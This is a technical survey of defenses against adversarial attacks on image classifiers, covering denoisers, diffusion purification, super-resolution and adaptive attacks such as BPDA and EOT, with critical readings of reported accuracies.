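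The new denoiser lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. It also protected a ResNet that was not used in its training, raising accuracy at the same budget from 38.4% to 71.7%. A denoiser trained for that ResNet reached 72.9%. A denoiser trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes raised accuracy on the other 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%. These results are good evidence that one module can protect many classifiers.

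The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones because the denoiser removed part of the perturbation but also added a pattern that pushed the classifier toward the right answer. Liao and colleagues call it an "anti-adversarial transformer", which is probably more accurate than "denoiser".

The claim that denoising needs no assumption about the attack is weaker for the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, because they trained it on images attacked with FGSM and its iterative version, the same methods they used in the tests. Some of the attacks they called white-box were actually grey-box, because they were computed without the denoiser. A version of this denoiser won the black-box competition that Kurakin and colleagues ran in 2017.

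### Denoising inside the network

If a perturbation grows from layer to layer, it makes sense to remove noise between the layers too. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared the feature maps of clean and attacked images. The features responded mainly to the object in clean images, but in attacked images they also responded strongly to irrelevant parts of the background.

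Xie and colleagues added four denoising blocks to ResNet-152. The best version used non-local means, which replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight f is larger for positions with similar features, and C is a normalizing factor. Averaging tends to preserve patterns that recur across an object and to cancel isolated responses. It can also remove useful detail, so the block passes the result through a small learned layer and adds the output to the original features. Removing the learned layer lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network failed to train when the original features were not added back.

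This method loses the main convenience of denoising because it relies on adversarially training the whole network. Xie and colleagues trained with 30-step PGD and a perturbation budget of 16/256. Training ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, even without the denoising blocks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best result, Inception v3 | not given | 27.9% | not tested |
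| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Same, with four denoising blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The attacks in this table use ImageNet images and an l-infinity budget of 16/256. They are white-box, so the attacker could compute gradients through the denoising blocks. But each attack must produce a randomly chosen wrong class, which is usually harder than causing an error of any kind, so the scores are not comparable with results for untargeted attacks.

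Most of the improvement from 27.9% to 55.7% came from better adversarial training and a different network. The denoising blocks added 3.2 points against 10-step PGD and 3.4 against 2,000-step PGD. Blocks with a similar design but no denoising operation helped less, so the gain did not come just from making the network larger.

The blocks also raised clean accuracy by three points, but only in adversarially trained networks. After ordinary training, accuracy was 78.91% without them and 79.08% with them, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. Even with the blocks, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by almost 14 points.

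Xie and colleagues also ran the five best attacks from the 2017 competition at a budget of 32, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under all five. The denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which had won that competition, scored 0.04%. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, and 46.4% with the four blocks. Both teams had trained at budgets of up to 16, so the larger budget does not explain the difference. Apparently a learned pixel denoiser can do well on average against many attacks and still fail almost completely against one or two.

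### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to reverse a gradual process of adding noise. Nie and colleagues realized that such a model could serve as a denoiser without training on attacked images or needing any information about the classifier.

DiffPure starts by adding random noise to the input. Time t runs from 0, the original image, to 1, almost pure noise, and DiffPure stops early, at a chosen time t* called the diffusion length. The noisy image is

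x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε

where xₐ is the attacked image, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* increases. The first term fades the image while the second adds noise.

In the usual schedule, the noise rate β(t) rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, and α is e raised to minus the integral of β from 0 to t*. At t* = 0.1, the integral is 0.1 × 0.1 + 19.9 × 0.1²/2 ≈ 0.11, so α is about 0.90. The image's pixel values are then multiplied by √0.90 ≈ 0.95, and the added noise has a standard deviation of √0.10 ≈ 0.32.

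Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, and fading reduces it to 0.059. The typical noise at any single pixel value is therefore more than five times the largest possible perturbation.

Adding random noise to a clean image many separate times produces a cloud of possible images centered on a faded version of the original. Doing the same to its attacked copy produces a second cloud, centered on a faded version of that copy. As t* increases, the centers move closer together and both clouds spread out, so they overlap more. Nie and colleagues proved more generally that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images, a measure of how different they are, always falls as noise increases, until the two are identical.

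The theorem does not guarantee that the remaining difference is small at a useful diffusion length. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget, the two centers at t* = 0.1 are about 3.3 apart in straight-line distance, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Someone who knew the attacker's pattern could still detect it easily, because tiny coordinated changes add up, as they do in a classifier.

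Purification therefore depends heavily on the second stage, which removes the noise. The diffusion model estimates the score, ∇ log pₜ(x), which is the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable, given the clean images the model trained on. DiffPure moves the image a little in that direction, adds a little fresh noise and repeats, taking 100 steps to go from t* = 0.1 back to 0. According to *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), a model trained only on clean images tends to pull any input toward them, and an adversarial pattern should disappear along with the noise because the model has not learned to restore it.

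DiffPure was much more robust with the fresh noise than without it. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it scored 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A version that denoised without fresh noise had 90.79% clean accuracy but only 39.86% robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues suggest that a deterministic process is easier to attack. Their experiment can't determine whether randomness helps by removing more of the perturbation or merely by making the attacker's gradients less reliable.

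Purification is also slow. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image on an Nvidia V100 GPU took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at t* = 0.1. Nie and colleagues therefore considered the method unsuitable for real-time use.

### How much noise to add

Adding noise obscures both the perturbation and the picture. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that the perturbation survives if too little noise is added, while too much noise destroys the content of the image. A heavily noised photograph of a cat might look just as much like a small dog, and the diffusion model may then produce a clean, convincing picture of the dog.

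Nie and colleagues showed that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the perturbation plus two terms that increase with the diffusion length. This bound is smallest when no noise is added. The case for adding noise rests instead on experiments and on the fact that noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) provides the clearest measurements. It introduces a stronger attack on diffusion purification and tests it at four diffusion lengths on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The noise levels below follow from the usual schedule.

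| Diffusion length | Noise deviation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 71.88% | 12.46% |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 68.75% | 24.62% |
| 0.15 | 0.46 | 67.79% | 28.13% |
| 0.20 | 0.58 | 65.62% | 26.83% |

Clean accuracy falls throughout, while robust accuracy more than doubles and then levels off. The small drop at the end is about seven of the 512 test images, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They attribute the poor results at short lengths partly to the attacker's gradients, which are easier to compute through fewer steps. If so, some of the benefit of a longer process comes from obstructing the attack rather than cleaning the image.

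The best length also depends on the attack. For their main CIFAR-10 results, Nie and colleagues used 0.1 against l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 and 0.075 against l2 perturbations of 0.5, and they found 0.15 best against StAdv. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to compromise, but a single setting of 0.125 still did well when they tested it against all three.

Recent designs try to avoid the conflict by treating parts of the image or stages of the process differently. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds strong noise only where the classifier's internal activity is highest, on the theory that perturbations there do the most damage. It adds weak noise elsewhere, which preserves more detail. The diffusion model first fills in the heavily noised regions from their surroundings, as though they were missing, and then denoises the whole image as usual.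 An attacker may be able to influence which regions get strong noise, because the method chooses them from the classifier's response to the attacked image.

Another approach is to add more noise everywhere and use the input to steer the image back. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* steered the denoising toward the input so that randomness would not carry the result too far from the original picture. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) later argued in *NADD* that this can rebuild the perturbation when the input is an adversarial example. Their method instead steers toward a random point far enough from the input to avoid copying the perturbation but close enough to keep the subject recognizable. The steering is strongest early in the denoising, when the image is noisiest, and stops before the end so that it does not restore the attacker's fine detail.

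Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 with a pretrained ResNet-50, about two points above the best earlier purifier. Their purifier uses a diffusion model that needs fewer steps, and it takes 1.08 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100, compared with 47 seconds for the earlier one. The adversarially trained Swin-L, a much larger network, scores about 62% under the same attack and budget, although Nguyen and colleagues describe their accuracy as a record for adversarial training as well as purification.

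## The case for super-resolving the input

Most denoisers protect a classifier by removing detail, including some that belongs to the original image. Super-resolution adds detail instead. Its supporters hope the new detail will disrupt the attacker's pattern while preserving, or even sharpening, the features the classifier relies on. Like a denoiser, a super-resolution network leaves the classifier unchanged. It doesn't need training on attacked images, and pretrained networks are available to download.

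### How super-resolution is supposed to help

A super-resolution network learns from ordinary photographs. The training program shrinks a sharp photograph x to a small version s, runs s through the network H, and adjusts the network's weights w to bring the output closer to the original. With the average absolute difference as the loss, this is

min over w of E [ |H(s) − x| ]

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels, so the network has to infer most of them. Many different sharp images shrink to the same small one, and the network can only produce what was typical in its training photographs. Three neighboring gray values of 50, 125 and 200 might come from a gradual change in brightness or from a hard edge through the middle pixel. Interpolation, which computes new pixels from their neighbors by a fixed rule, produces the gradual change, but a trained network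 will often produce the hard edge because such edges are common in photographs.

In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) proposed using a super-resolution network as a defense. Very few possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs, and researchers commonly assume that these lie on a thin surface, called the natural image manifold, within the space of all images. Mustafa and colleagues suppose that an adversarial perturbation pushes a photograph slightly off this surface. A network trained to produce natural detail should then move the image back to where the classifier is reliable.

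To test this, they trained a version of Inception v3 on 10,000 pairs to tell clean images from attacked ones. It was right 99.6% of the time, and it labeled about 91% of the super-resolved images as clean. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the detector had learned the traces of particular attacks, and super-resolution could erase those traces without returning the image to the manifold.

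The training objective is a bigger problem for the argument. Training a network to enlarge clean photographs does not reward it for ignoring a perturbation, so it may enlarge the perturbation along with the rest of the image. Mustafa and colleagues accept that their network may not handle noise and put a denoiser in front of it.

### The pipeline and its grey-box results

The denoiser uses soft thresholding of wavelet coefficients, with a separate threshold for each band of detail:

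t = σₙ² / σₓ

σₙ is the assumed noise level, which they set to 0.04, and σₓ is the estimated standard deviation of the clean detail in that band. The threshold is 0.008 when σₓ is 0.2 and rises to 0.08 when σₓ is 0.02, so thresholding removes almost everything from faint bands and very little from strongly textured ones.

EDSR, a network trained on high-resolution photographs, then doubles the width and height of the denoised image. Each of its many blocks adds a correction to the block's input, which suits the network to fine detail. The enlarged image then goes to the classifier. Inception v3 can accept the larger image because it averages its features over all positions before the final layer. Mustafa and colleagues expect this averaging to dilute what is left of the perturbation.

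Their most useful test uses the 1,000 development images from the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues ran. The classifier is Inception v3.

| Attack | No defense | Defended, grey-box | Defended, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 22.1% | 87.5% | 60.7% |
| FGSM, 5/255 | 20.0% | 79.9% | 49.5% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 23.1% | 70.1% | 36.0% |
| I-FGSM, 16/255 | 10.1% | 90.1% | 30.7% |
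| MI-FGSM, 16/255 | 1.4% | 89.8% | 30.6% |
| C&W | 0.3% | 90.7% | not tested |
| DI²FGSM, 16/255 | 1.7% | 63.8% | not tested |
| MDI²FGSM, 16/255 | 0.6% | 28.7% | not tested |

I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. DI²FGSM computes its gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image, and MDI²FGSM does the same with momentum.

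The strongest evidence for the method comes from the grey-box results. Against I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and C&W, the defended classifier scores within about a point of its clean accuracy. On the same images, Guo and colleagues' total variance minimization, combined with rebuilding each image from small pieces of clean ones, scored 80.9% against I-FGSM and 88.8% on clean images. Pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with their neighbors and then denoises, scored 86.2% against I-FGSM and 86.5% on clean images. Most of the benefit comes from EDSR, which reached 89.7% against I-FGSM without the wavelet step. The wavelet step helps more against DI²FGSM, raising accuracy from 48.9% to 63.8%.

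However, FGSM does more damage than I-FGSM, though it is the cruder attack. FGSM at 10/255 leaves 70.1% accuracy, while I-FGSM leaves 90.1% with a larger perturbation budget. Iterative attacks tend to fit a perturbation so closely to one network and one exact set of pixels that almost any change to the image makes it ineffective. The high accuracy against them therefore reflects the fragility of the attacks as well as the strength of the defense.

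Super-resolution is much less effective against perturbations built to tolerate resizing. MDI²FGSM, which resizes the image at random while computing the perturbation, reduces accuracy to 28.7% even though the attacker knows nothing about the defense. Mustafa and colleagues compared a photograph with its super-resolved version and found that the super-resolution network had removed most of the perturbation but left a sparse trace.

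### What an informed attacker does, and what clean images lose

In Mustafa and colleagues' own table, their defense's accuracy under I-FGSM falls from 90.1% to 30.7% when the attacker knows the pipeline. This contradicts their conclusion that it "operates equally well for black and white-box attacks". Accuracy may be even lower under a stronger attack, since I-FGSM left the undefended network with 10.1% accuracy and C&W left it with 0.3%.

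They base the claim partly on a further test with BPDA and EOT, two techniques for attacking defenses that hide their gradients or behave randomly (the next section explains both). They report that these attacks largely failed, and that PGD with EOT at 8/255 lowered accuracy by only 8.9%. But in the white-box column, a single FGSM step at 5/255 lowered accuracy by 41 points on images from the same collection. An attack with many steps and a larger budget should do at least as much damage, so the PGD attack probably was not working properly.

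They also write that the defense "does not hamper the classifier's performance on clean images", but on the competition images it lowered clean accuracy from 95.9% to 90.9%. In their other main test, on 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, the loss was smaller for Inception v3, which kept 97.0%, and Inception-ResNet v2, which kept 98.2%, but not for ResNet-50, which kept 93.9%.

For this second test, Mustafa and colleagues used only images that the classifier being tested had already classified correctly. Every classifier therefore starts at 100%, and the scores look much higher than they would on ordinary images. Inception v3 normally classifies about 77% of ImageNet images correctly, so keeping 97.0% of those correct answers would give it an accuracy of about 75% on all images. Its 31.7% against MDI²FGSM likewise becomes about 24%. The selection can also exaggerate the loss in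 accuracy, because it excludes errors that super-resolution might correct. They show one such correction, and say that answers mostly change where the classifier's top two classes were almost tied.

Enlarging the images further reduces accuracy much more. On 500 of the preselected images, clean accuracy was 97.2% at twice the original size, 79.0% at three times and 59.2% at four times. Accuracy under the C&W attack was only slightly lower, at 95.8%, 77.7% and 58.9%, so the defense itself causes nearly all the errors at four times the size. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra high-frequency detail. Another possible cause is that objects in the enlarged image are several times bigger than those the classifier trained on.

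Super-resolved images can also serve as training data. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a 110-layer ResNet, Mustafa and colleagues added them to adversarial training on FGSM examples. Clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 87.4%, but accuracy under ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.02 rose only from 7.8% to 10.2%.

### Resizing or learned detail?

If the classifier's protection comes from natural detail, simple enlargement should do little. Mustafa and colleagues tested this too, on the competition images with the same classifier. Doubling the image size with nearest-neighbor interpolation copies each pixel into a two-by-two block and adds no detail.

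| Attack | No defense | Nearest neighbor | EDSR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 94.9% | 90.4% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 22.1% | 74.2% | 87.1% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 23.1% | 52.9% | 69.8% |
| I-FGSM, 16/255 | 10.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| C&W | 0.3% | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| MDI²FGSM, 16/255 | 0.6% | 16.1% | 26.1% |

Copying pixels accounts for more than 90% of the improvement against I-FGSM and C&W, and about 60% against MDI²FGSM and the larger FGSM perturbation. The learned detail adds 3 to 17 points, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 1 point for copying.

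In one control, doubling an image by nearest neighbor and then halving it raised accuracy under I-FGSM from 10.1% to 45.9%, even though these steps should return the same image. Rounding may explain part of the rise, because attacks compute perturbations as fractions and saving the image rounds every value to a whole number. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* that conversion to an ordinary image format alone made about 38% of their AutoAttack examples on ImageNet fail. Accuracy restored on such examples may therefore have little to do with the defense.

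The detail that a super-resolution network learns to add matters more for some classifiers than for others. In *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge*, Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues (2021) wanted to run the defense on small devices, for which EDSR, with 42 million weights, is far too large. They compared EDSR with much smaller networks on 5,000 preselected ImageNet images, under grey-box PGD at 8/255. They applied JPEG compression and wavelet denoising to every defended image before upscaling it.

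| Enlargement | Weights | MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | none | 6.01% | 17.07% | 10.24% |
| Nearest neighbor | none | 15.91% | 31.48% | 69.15% |
| SESR-M2 | about 10,600 | 34.72% | 49.66% | 69.49% |
| EDSR | 42 million | 32.49% | 46.43% | 69.57% |

A trained super-resolution network is hardly better than copying pixels when the classifier is Inception v3, which Mustafa and colleagues used in most of their tests. The trained network adds 15 to 19 points for ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier for phones. Bhardwaj and colleagues could not explain the difference.

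The size of the super-resolution network made almost no difference to robustness. SESR-M2 has about 4,000 times fewer weights than EDSR and reconstructs photographs less accurately, yet it protected ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 slightly better. If the defense worked by returning images to the manifold of natural images, EDSR should have protected the classifiers better, because its reconstructions are more accurate.

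The result is promising for small devices. According to a manufacturer's performance estimator, SESR-M2 and MobileNet-V2 together can process about 15 images a second on a chip designed for microcontrollers, compared with about five with FSRCNN, an earlier compact network, in place of SESR-M2. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a grey-box attacker realistic because a company may install a public classifier behind a super-resolution network that outsiders can't obtain. They did not report clean accuracy with the defense in place or test an attacker who has extracted the network from the device.

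### Super-resolution before diffusion

Super-resolution can also prepare an image for a diffusion purifier such as DiffPure. A diffusion model trains on clean images with random noise added, so it may steer an attacked image in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces PuriFlow, a method meant to repair some of the damage beforehand. PuriFlow doubles the size of the image with a super-resolution network, shrinks it back, and then adds and removes noise as DiffPure does.

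They chose this order after comparing clean and purified images inside VGG-19, an older image classifier. Super-resolution was better than diffusion at restoring features in the early layers, which respond to fine detail. Diffusion purified images more effectively overall, and combining the two brought features closer to those of the clean image in every layer.

A test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet separates the two components. It uses a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, aimed only at the classifier, and a very short diffusion length of 0.01.

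| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 0.00% | about 0 |
| Super-resolution | 73.68% | 30.70% | 0.01 |
| Diffusion | 74.52% | 38.37% | 1.08 |
| Both | 74.00% | 49.92% | 1.09 |

Super-resolution alone recovers less than a third of the images, even though this attacker does not know it is being used. That is well below the scores Mustafa and colleagues reported for iterative attacks, but the settings differ in several ways, including the classifier, the images and the shrinking step. Adding super-resolution to diffusion raises robust accuracy by more than 11 points, lowers clean accuracy by half a point and takes almost no extra time.

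The evidence for PuriFlow against informed attackers comes from other tests. The supplement to *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* describes running four attacks on the entire pipeline: AutoAttack, DiffAttack, BPDA with EOT, and PGD with EOT. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, PuriFlow scored 71.68% on clean images and 52.92% under attack, while diffusion alone scored 67.79% and 40.93%. PuriFlow used a slightly shorter diffusion length, 0.13 instead of 0.15, which helps clean accuracy. But the supplement reports 70.96% clean accuracy for PuriFlow at 0.15, so most of its advantage on clean images remains at equal lengths. Robust accuracy was measured on only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about two points, much smaller than the 12-point gain.

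Under DiffAttack, which Kang and colleagues designed to attack diffusion purifiers, ImageNet accuracy fell to 28.13% with diffusion alone and 43.75% with PuriFlow. On CIFAR-10, with a 70-layer wide ResNet, PuriFlow scored 86.91% under AutoAttack at 8/255 but only 59.47% under DiffAttack, so the AutoAttack figure greatly overstates the protection.

The gain nearly disappears under PGD with EOT. Park and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, combining super-resolution with a newer and stronger diffusion purifier. With a 28-layer wide ResNet, accuracy rose from 59.37% to 60.76%, a difference of about seven images out of 512. An adversarially trained network of the same design reached 66.01% under this attack, but its clean accuracy was 87.51%, compared with 94.14% for the purifier.

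Park and colleagues also try to prove that enlarging and then shrinking an image moves it toward the natural manifold, but their proof is invalid. It assumes an ideal network that leaves clean images unchanged, and concludes that such a network removes the part of a perturbation that points away from the manifold. Copying each pixel into a two-by-two block and then averaging the block meets that assumption but removes no perturbation, because it leaves every image unchanged. Evidence that a real network removes perturbations has to come from experiments.

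Repeating the super-resolution step improves robustness only up to a point, and it lowers clean accuracy. Over three rounds without diffusion, on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy rose and then leveled off while clean accuracy fell. The images also moved further from the originals, while the classifier's loss on them decreased. Park and colleagues compare this to generating images to suit the classifier.

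The degree of enlargement matters much less in PuriFlow than it did for Mustafa and colleagues. With a diffusion length of 0.09, clean accuracy was 72.97% at twice the original size, 72.41% at four times and 71.26% at eight times. Because PuriFlow shrinks the image again before classifying it, this result supports the suspicion that accuracy collapsed at four times the size in the earlier work mainly because the classifier was given oversized objects.

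### Blurring first

EDSR adds detail to the pixels it receives, so a perturbation can pass through to the output. Dai and colleagues argue that a diffusion-based super-resolution network isolates the output from the perturbation better, because it generates the picture from noise and uses the small image as a guide. They use ResShift, which needs only 15 steps and was trained to restore images degraded by blur and random noise. Their method is "gradient-free", meaning that the defender computes no gradients to steer the diffusion. This makes it fast, at 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image.

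One defense blurs the image with a filter called adversarial anti-aliasing before super-resolving it. On ImageNet, the filter replaces each pixel with the average of its 14 neighbors in a three-by-five block. If an attacker changes one pixel from 120 to 128 and leaves its neighbors alone, the filter removes the change from that pixel but adds a fourteenth of it to each neighbor.

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet and AutoAttack at 8/255, the blur alone gave 55.85% robust accuracy, ResShift alone 41.23%, and the two together 67.61%, with 75.28% clean accuracy. Blurring is thus the more effective half of the defense. It also produced most of the gain when applied before DiffPure, raising robust accuracy from 43.89% to 65.28%, and adding ResShift raised it to 69.44%. Wider blurs damage the image, and a seven-by-seven filter lowered clean accuracy to 68.31% without improving robustness.

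The tests described as white-box leave out the most important step, the blur. Dai and colleagues implemented it in a way that stops gradients from passing through, and they let the attacker compute gradients only for the diffusion part. They list the blocked gradients as an advantage that "significantly" improves robust accuracy. But a blur is a weighted average, so its exact gradient is easy to compute. An attacker could rewrite the blur in a line or two of code and attack the whole pipeline. Until someone does, the 66.87% they report on ImageNet under PGD with EOT at 4/255 only measures robustness against an attacker who lacks the blur's gradient. Dai and colleagues themselves recommend using the purified images mainly to detect attacks, because purification leaves images of relatively low quality.

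### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker, can change the pixels in a small region of an image by any amount. Super-resolution alone is a poor defense against such patches. According to *SuperPure* (Khalili, Park and colleagues, 2025), it often leaves large patches partly intact and sometimes sharpens them.

Khalili and colleagues use super-resolution to find the patch instead. SuperPure averages each four-by-four block of pixels into one, then rebuilds the image at its original size with Real-ESRGAN, a network trained partly against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real photographs. Neighboring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so the network can restore a wall or an animal's fur fairly well from the averages, but not the irregular pattern of a patch. The mean squared error was about 0.61 inside patches and 0.08 elsewhere.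 SuperPure masks the pixels that differ most from the rebuilt version and repeats the process until it finds almost no new ones. A variant called SuperPure+ then doubles the size of the image and shrinks it again, as PuriFlow does.

The following results are for a 152-layer ResNet on 5,000 ImageNet images. The attacker uses 100-step PGD against the undefended classifier and can set the pixels in the patch to any value. The last column shows results for DorPatch, an attack that scatters fainter changes over about 12% of the image.

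| Defense | No patch | 48×48 patch | 96×96 patch | DorPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.70% | 14.28% | 0.10% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 68.98% | 41.28% | 19.66% | 0% |
| SuperPure | 71.20% | 68.52% | 58.18% | 0% |
| SuperPure+ | 79.86% | 74.20% | 57.84% | 59% |

PatchCleanser, the main alternative, covers parts of the image in turn and can prove some of its answers correct for patches up to a given size. SuperPure has no such guarantee, but it is more accurate in this comparison and takes 0.58 seconds per image instead of 37. SuperPure's masking fails completely against DorPatch, whose changes are too faint to cross the threshold, so all the protection comes from the final super-resolution step. But with EfficientNet-B0, a smaller classifier, that step lowered accuracy on large 96-by-96 patches from 41.86% to 28.22%, perhaps because it sharpened what the mask had missed.

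SuperPure also provides the clearest comparison with plain interpolation under a white-box attack. An attacker who knows that the defense shrinks and enlarges the image can make the patch smooth enough to pass through unchanged. Against 48-by-48 patches designed this way, ordinary shrinking and enlarging kept 9.12% accuracy, while SuperPure kept 60.38%. The trained network therefore seems to contribute far more against an informed attacker than it did in the grey-box tests on Inception v3. However, Khalili and colleagues partly credit SuperPure's robustness to operations that do not preserve gradients predictably, so the defense may be masking gradients.

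Khalili and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that enlarging and shrinking images without any masking raised clean accuracy by about ten points or more on all five classifiers they tried. Park and colleagues, using a network from the same Real-ESRGAN project, saw ResNet-50 lose 2.5 points. The starting scores may explain the difference. Khalili and colleagues report that EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy rose from 60.76% to 70.60%, but this network usually scores about 77% on ImageNet. Super-resolution may have been compensating for poor image preparation, in which case a correctly configured classifier would not see the same gain.

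## Do cleaned images stay safe when the attacker knows the defense?

Many of the best scores for denoising and super-resolution come from tests in which the attacker ignored the cleaning step. The super-resolution defense of Mustafa and colleagues lost most of its accuracy once the attacker accounted for the cleaning. Cleaning usually leaves part of the perturbation behind, and an attacker who knows the cleaning method can design the perturbation so that the remaining part still causes a misclassification.

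### How much harm a remainder can do

Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested an idealized denoiser in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. They perturbed 10,000 ImageNet photographs to fool ResNet-152, which classifies 79% of clean images correctly. Because they had the clean version of every photograph, they could isolate the perturbation and remove an exact share of it without damaging the picture.

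At 8/255, deleting a random half of an FGSM perturbation barely changed the classifier's accuracy, and deleting 80% raised it only from 11% to 17%. At 1/255 the same treatment helped more, but accuracy stayed nearly 30 points below that on clean images. PGD perturbations were easier to weaken, which fits the earlier evidence that iterative attacks are fragile.

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains why so little is enough. Suppose a linear classifier reads the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who moves each value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by

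150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

If a denoiser restores four fifths of the values, the rest still shift the score by 0.94. If every value moves up or down by 8/255 at random instead, the typical shift is only

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The fifth of the attack that survives denoising therefore does nearly 80 times as much harm as full-strength random noise. To make the attack no more harmful than the noise, the denoiser would have to remove about 99.7% of it. Niu and colleagues saw the same contrast in ResNet-152, where adding random noise to clean images had no obvious effect on accuracy.

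Many denoisers concentrate on fine detail because they assume the perturbation is mostly there. Niu and colleagues tested this by splitting PGD perturbations into a coarse band and three bands of detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). At 8/255, accuracy was 2% after they deleted the coarse band and 0% after they deleted any one of the detail bands. Deleting all the detail and keeping the coarse band also failed to restore accuracy. It recovered to 70% only when they deleted the coarse band and two detail bands. This counts against JPEG compression and wavelet shrinkage, which leave coarse structure almost untouched.

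The experiment is unfair to denoisers in one respect, because it deletes parts of the perturbation at random or by frequency, whereas a trained denoiser can learn which parts do the most damage, as the one by Liao and colleagues did. But an attacker who knows that denoiser can look for damaging changes that it doesn't remove.

### Attacking through the cleaner

To find such changes, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss L(f(g(x)), y), where g is the cleaner and f the classifier. Backpropagation computes it easily if g is smooth and deterministic. But rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a purifier that adds random noise has a different gradient on every run. Both cause gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues used a separate technique against each in 2018.

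Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, runs the real cleaner forward but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Since a cleaned image usually resembles the input, the simplest substitute is a function that leaves the image unchanged:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

One defense rounds color values to eight levels, so that 120 becomes 109. Raising 120 to 121 still gives 109, so the true gradient is zero. The BPDA attack instead checks whether raising the 109 would increase the loss, and if so, it raises the 120. If the attack can change each value by up to 8, the 120 eventually reaches 128, which rounds to 146.

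Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over K runs of the cleaner, each with its own random numbers ξₖ:

(1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(g(x, ξₖ)), y)

Averaging ten runs reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about three. It also makes the attack take ten times as much computation, which matters when each run uses a diffusion model.

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques against the image transformations of Guo and colleagues, including total variance minimization, and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. Against PixelDefend, which purified CIFAR-10 images with an early generative model, they reduced accuracy to 9%. Shin and Song had already bypassed JPEG compression in 2017 by making it differentiable, according to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025).

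Defenders then began to test their own defenses with BPDA and EOT, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defenses from leading machine learning conferences, even though the developers had tried to test them adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such testing cannot be automated, because each defense needs an attack tuned to it.

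An exact gradient can make a defense look stronger than it is, as Räber and colleagues show. They placed Hyperprior, a neural network for image compression, in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked 50,000 ImageNet photographs at 4/255. Ten-step PGD with the true gradient left accuracy at 78.84%, essentially the same as on clean images. PGD aimed at the classifier alone, by an attacker who did not know about the compression, lowered it to 48.76%. When they trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient instead, accuracy fell to 0.98%. In another test, replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers made almost no difference to PGD, so the true gradient had been useless to the attacker.

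### Diffusion purification under repeated testing

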